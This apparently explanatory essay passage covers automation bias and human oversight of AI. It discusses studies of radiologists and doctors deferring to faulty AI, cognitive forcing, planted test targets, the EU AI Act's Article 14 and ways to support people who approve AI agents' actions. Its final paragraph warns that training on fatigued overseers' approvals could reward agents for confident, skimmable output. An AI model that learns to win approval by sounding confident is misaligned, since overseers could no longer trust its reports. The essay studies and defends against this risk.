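Accountability did less for professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of the pilots in their cockpit study accountable, it had no significant effect on performance, perhaps because most pilots already know they will have to answer for their mistakes. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But this finding comes from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

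Accountability is easy to introduce, but it can make people defer too much to the machine if they have to answer for disagreeing with it instead of for being right. An experiment with radiologists found signs of this.

### Records and boxes

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three sessions, they saw results that they believed came from an AI program but that the researchers had made up, and 12 of the 90 were wrong. The researchers told them either that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would be deleted. In one session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal.

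| | Cancers missed when the AI had missed them | False alarms when the AI had raised one |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists raised significantly fewer false alarms when they thought the AI's result would be deleted. They also missed fewer cancers, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to contradict an AI if the disagreement will be on record, because agreeing looks safer in a lawsuit. Nobody could sue over these X-rays, so the effect might be stronger in a hospital.

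Deleting the results has a serious drawback, because the hospital can no longer find out how often the AI misleads its staff. Keeping them in a separate log for audits might preserve most of the benefit.

When the AI put boxes on the X-rays it called abnormal, radiologists also missed fewer of the cancers on X-rays it had called normal, which had no boxes. The share they missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes save effort on the abnormal X-rays and leave more attention for the others. However, the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times, so familiarity could explain the improvement just as well.

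These differences are small in absolute terms. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the experiment, which left five. Each read four cases with missed cancers, so the effect of the box comes to two or three readings out of 20. In every AI session, radiologists also made far more errors on the 12 misleading cases than they had without AI, so neither display choice removed most of the harm.

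### Judging before the machine does

Cognitive forcing means making people think about a case before they can accept a machine's answer. In the simplest version, they first commit to their own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To trust or to think* (2021) that such measures reduced over-reliance on AI. De Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced it by showing people only part of the AI's explanation.

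A trial with doctors was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

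The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it deteriorate. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

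The 12.5-point gap is weak evidence that answering first did harm. An approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The gap between the groups changed significantly from block to block, but over all four blocks they were about equally accurate. The trial therefore found no benefit from cognitive forcing, and it remains uncertain whether it did any harm.

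The participants who answered first were still listening as well as before, because their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. They must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Answering first makes people examine the evidence, but it does not help them decide which answer to trust when theirs differs from the AI's.

Given what the researchers had told them, deferring was often reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and believes that the AI is right about 96%. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

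(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

If the AI's true accuracy has fallen to 50%, the chance is only 20%. The doctor's mistake is to keep using the old figure. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Over the four blocks, participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much as their trust in the AI.

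Answering first does produce a record that could reveal such a malfunction. With the figures above, the doctor should disagree with a working AI about 22% of the time, but about 80% of the time with an AI that is always wrong. If the AI were working, eight or more disagreements in ten cases would occur less than once in 5,000 such runs. A program that counted disagreements could therefore raise the alarm within a few cases, even if the doctor blamed their own hearing. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction.

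The trial was an extreme test, because an AI rarely goes from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so the effect of the clue can't be separated from the effect of the AI's errors. Participants had no patient to examine and no other medical information. Cognitive forcing may still help with an AI that makes occasional errors, which is a different problem from recognising that it has broken down. Cognitive forcing takes extra time on every case, but Schlicker and colleagues point out that the practice might help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

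### Going back to manual work

Another remedy is to turn the automation off from time to time. In the experiment in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, people in a flight simulation supervised an automated engine monitor while steering and managing fuel. Halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, some of them took over the engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures.

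The change required ten minutes of extra work in an hour and a half. The reason it helped is less clear. Doing the task by hand may have reminded people how the engine gauges behaved, or it may have broken the monotony, as a telephone call did in Mackworth's clock test. If monotony was the problem, a short break or a change of task might work as well.

Ten minutes of manual work may restore attention, but regular manual work may not preserve a skill over months. The Polish doctors who seemed to find fewer growths after AI arrived had continued to work without it on some days. If their decline was real, this unaided work did not prevent it, possibly because doctors who work unaided rarely learn what they have missed. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would show them what they missed and whether they were getting worse.

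Practice also needs to cover the skills that are weak. The airline pilots Casner studied had kept their hand-eye skills but had trouble with mental tasks, so an hour of hand flying in good weather would mostly exercise the skills they still had.

### Planting test targets

Airport security uses threat image projection to address the rarity of real threats. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This makes targets less rare, which should make screeners more willing to report one, and lets supervisors see how many each screener finds.

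If a machine adds an image of a weapon to one bag in 50, and each image takes 15 seconds to resolve, the images take five minutes per 1,000 bags. Targets would still appear in only about 2% of bags, so the prevalence effect would probably persist. Raising the share to 10% would probably improve detection more, but the images would then take 25 minutes per 1,000 bags, and screeners who report weapons more readily would also search more harmless bags by hand.

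Results from a small number of test targets are a poor guide to an individual screener's ability. If a screener finds 16 out of 20 targets, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, compared with about six points for 160 out of 200. An employer who disciplined screeners after 20 targets would often punish people who had just been unlucky.

Real bombs are so rare that an airport cannot show that planting fake ones helps screeners find the real ones. Evans and colleagues showed that the method is practical in medicine by slipping old mammograms into a clinic's work, although they did this to measure the prevalence effect, not to reduce it.

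When a hospital plants tumours in images to test readers who work with an automated monitor, the machine has to leave some of them unmarked. If it marks every one, readers learn to look at the marks and stop searching the rest of the image. The hospital also needs a reliable way to remove the planted tumours afterwards, so that nobody calls in a patient for a biopsy because of another patient's tumour.

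### What the law expects of overseers

Many rules for AI assume that a person will catch its mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output.

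Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this would apply to uses such as education and criminal justice from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Awareness alone seems to do little to prevent missed events. All of Bahner's students knew that the aid could fail and that they should check it, which is roughly what Article 14 asks for. Yet the first time the aid failed to flag a fault, most of those who had received only this warning missed it too. Skitka's lessons suggest that awareness can help people resist wrong advice, so the requirement has some use.

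People can also be aware of the problem and still rely too much on the machine. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one regular user of AI knew they were accepting its work without proper checks and called this a problem of discipline, not awareness. Another said that when they were very busy, they might not notice they were doing it. An advance warning is unlikely to change much for either of them.

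In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act makes the provider who builds the system responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, when the bias arises in the hospital or office that uses it, where managers decide how much time people have. The Act does require these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, because it is often impossible to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

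Planted cases would solve part of the enforcement problem, because the right answer is known in advance. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person alone. In the heart-sound trial, participants failed the first standard while the AI was reliable, scoring 81% against the AI's 90%, and failed the second after it deteriorated. A regulator could ask for a test like this instead of evidence that staff had read a warning.

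Awareness is only one part of Article 14, under which overseers should also be able to interpret, override and stop the system. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for useful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Time is probably the most expensive of these to provide. A radiologist whose workload leaves only 20 seconds per scan can make little use of the authority to disagree with the AI.

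*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends dashboards that explain the AI's output, along with set procedures for overriding it. A simple override procedure could make it easier for monitors to disagree with the AI. Explanations are riskier, given Romeo and Conti's warning about misplaced trust.

### Supporting people who oversee AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face many of these problems at once. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times during a task, and people who keep clicking "approve" soon stop reading what they are approving. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose many remedies for developers and employers. Some are familiar, such as recording one's own view first, regular work without AI, and planted errors, which they call canaries. If an overseer misses a canary, the employer can give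 them a break, a different task or retraining.

Other proposals would use human attention more sparingly. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to review, for a total of 100 minutes. If only ten of the actions could do lasting harm, asking about those alone would leave ten minutes for each. The agent could complete the rest in batches for the person to review together. This works only if somebody has correctly predicted which actions are dangerous, and an agent can do harm in ways that nobody foresaw.

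Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching overseers for signs of fatigue, such as spending less time on each review while approving just as much. A missed canary is better evidence, because an overseer might sensibly review faster when the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance. They also want employers to drop targets that reward the volume of work approved, and to avoid giving oversight to anyone who benefits from approval.

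The proposals draw on earlier research, but the paper does not test them on people who supervise agents. The heart-sound trial gives reason to doubt that recording one's own view first will be enough, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that it should be combined with other measures. An advantage of breaks, rotation and canaries is that they do not depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

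Better screens could help too, though the evidence is thin. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The researchers turned participants' comments into twelve recommendations for designers, but did not measure whether screens designed this way helped people find more errors. Concentrating on an AI's known weaknesses also makes people less likely to notice new ones.

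Poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more of it. Before training on these approvals, developers could reduce this risk by having someone check a sample of them against what the agent actually did.
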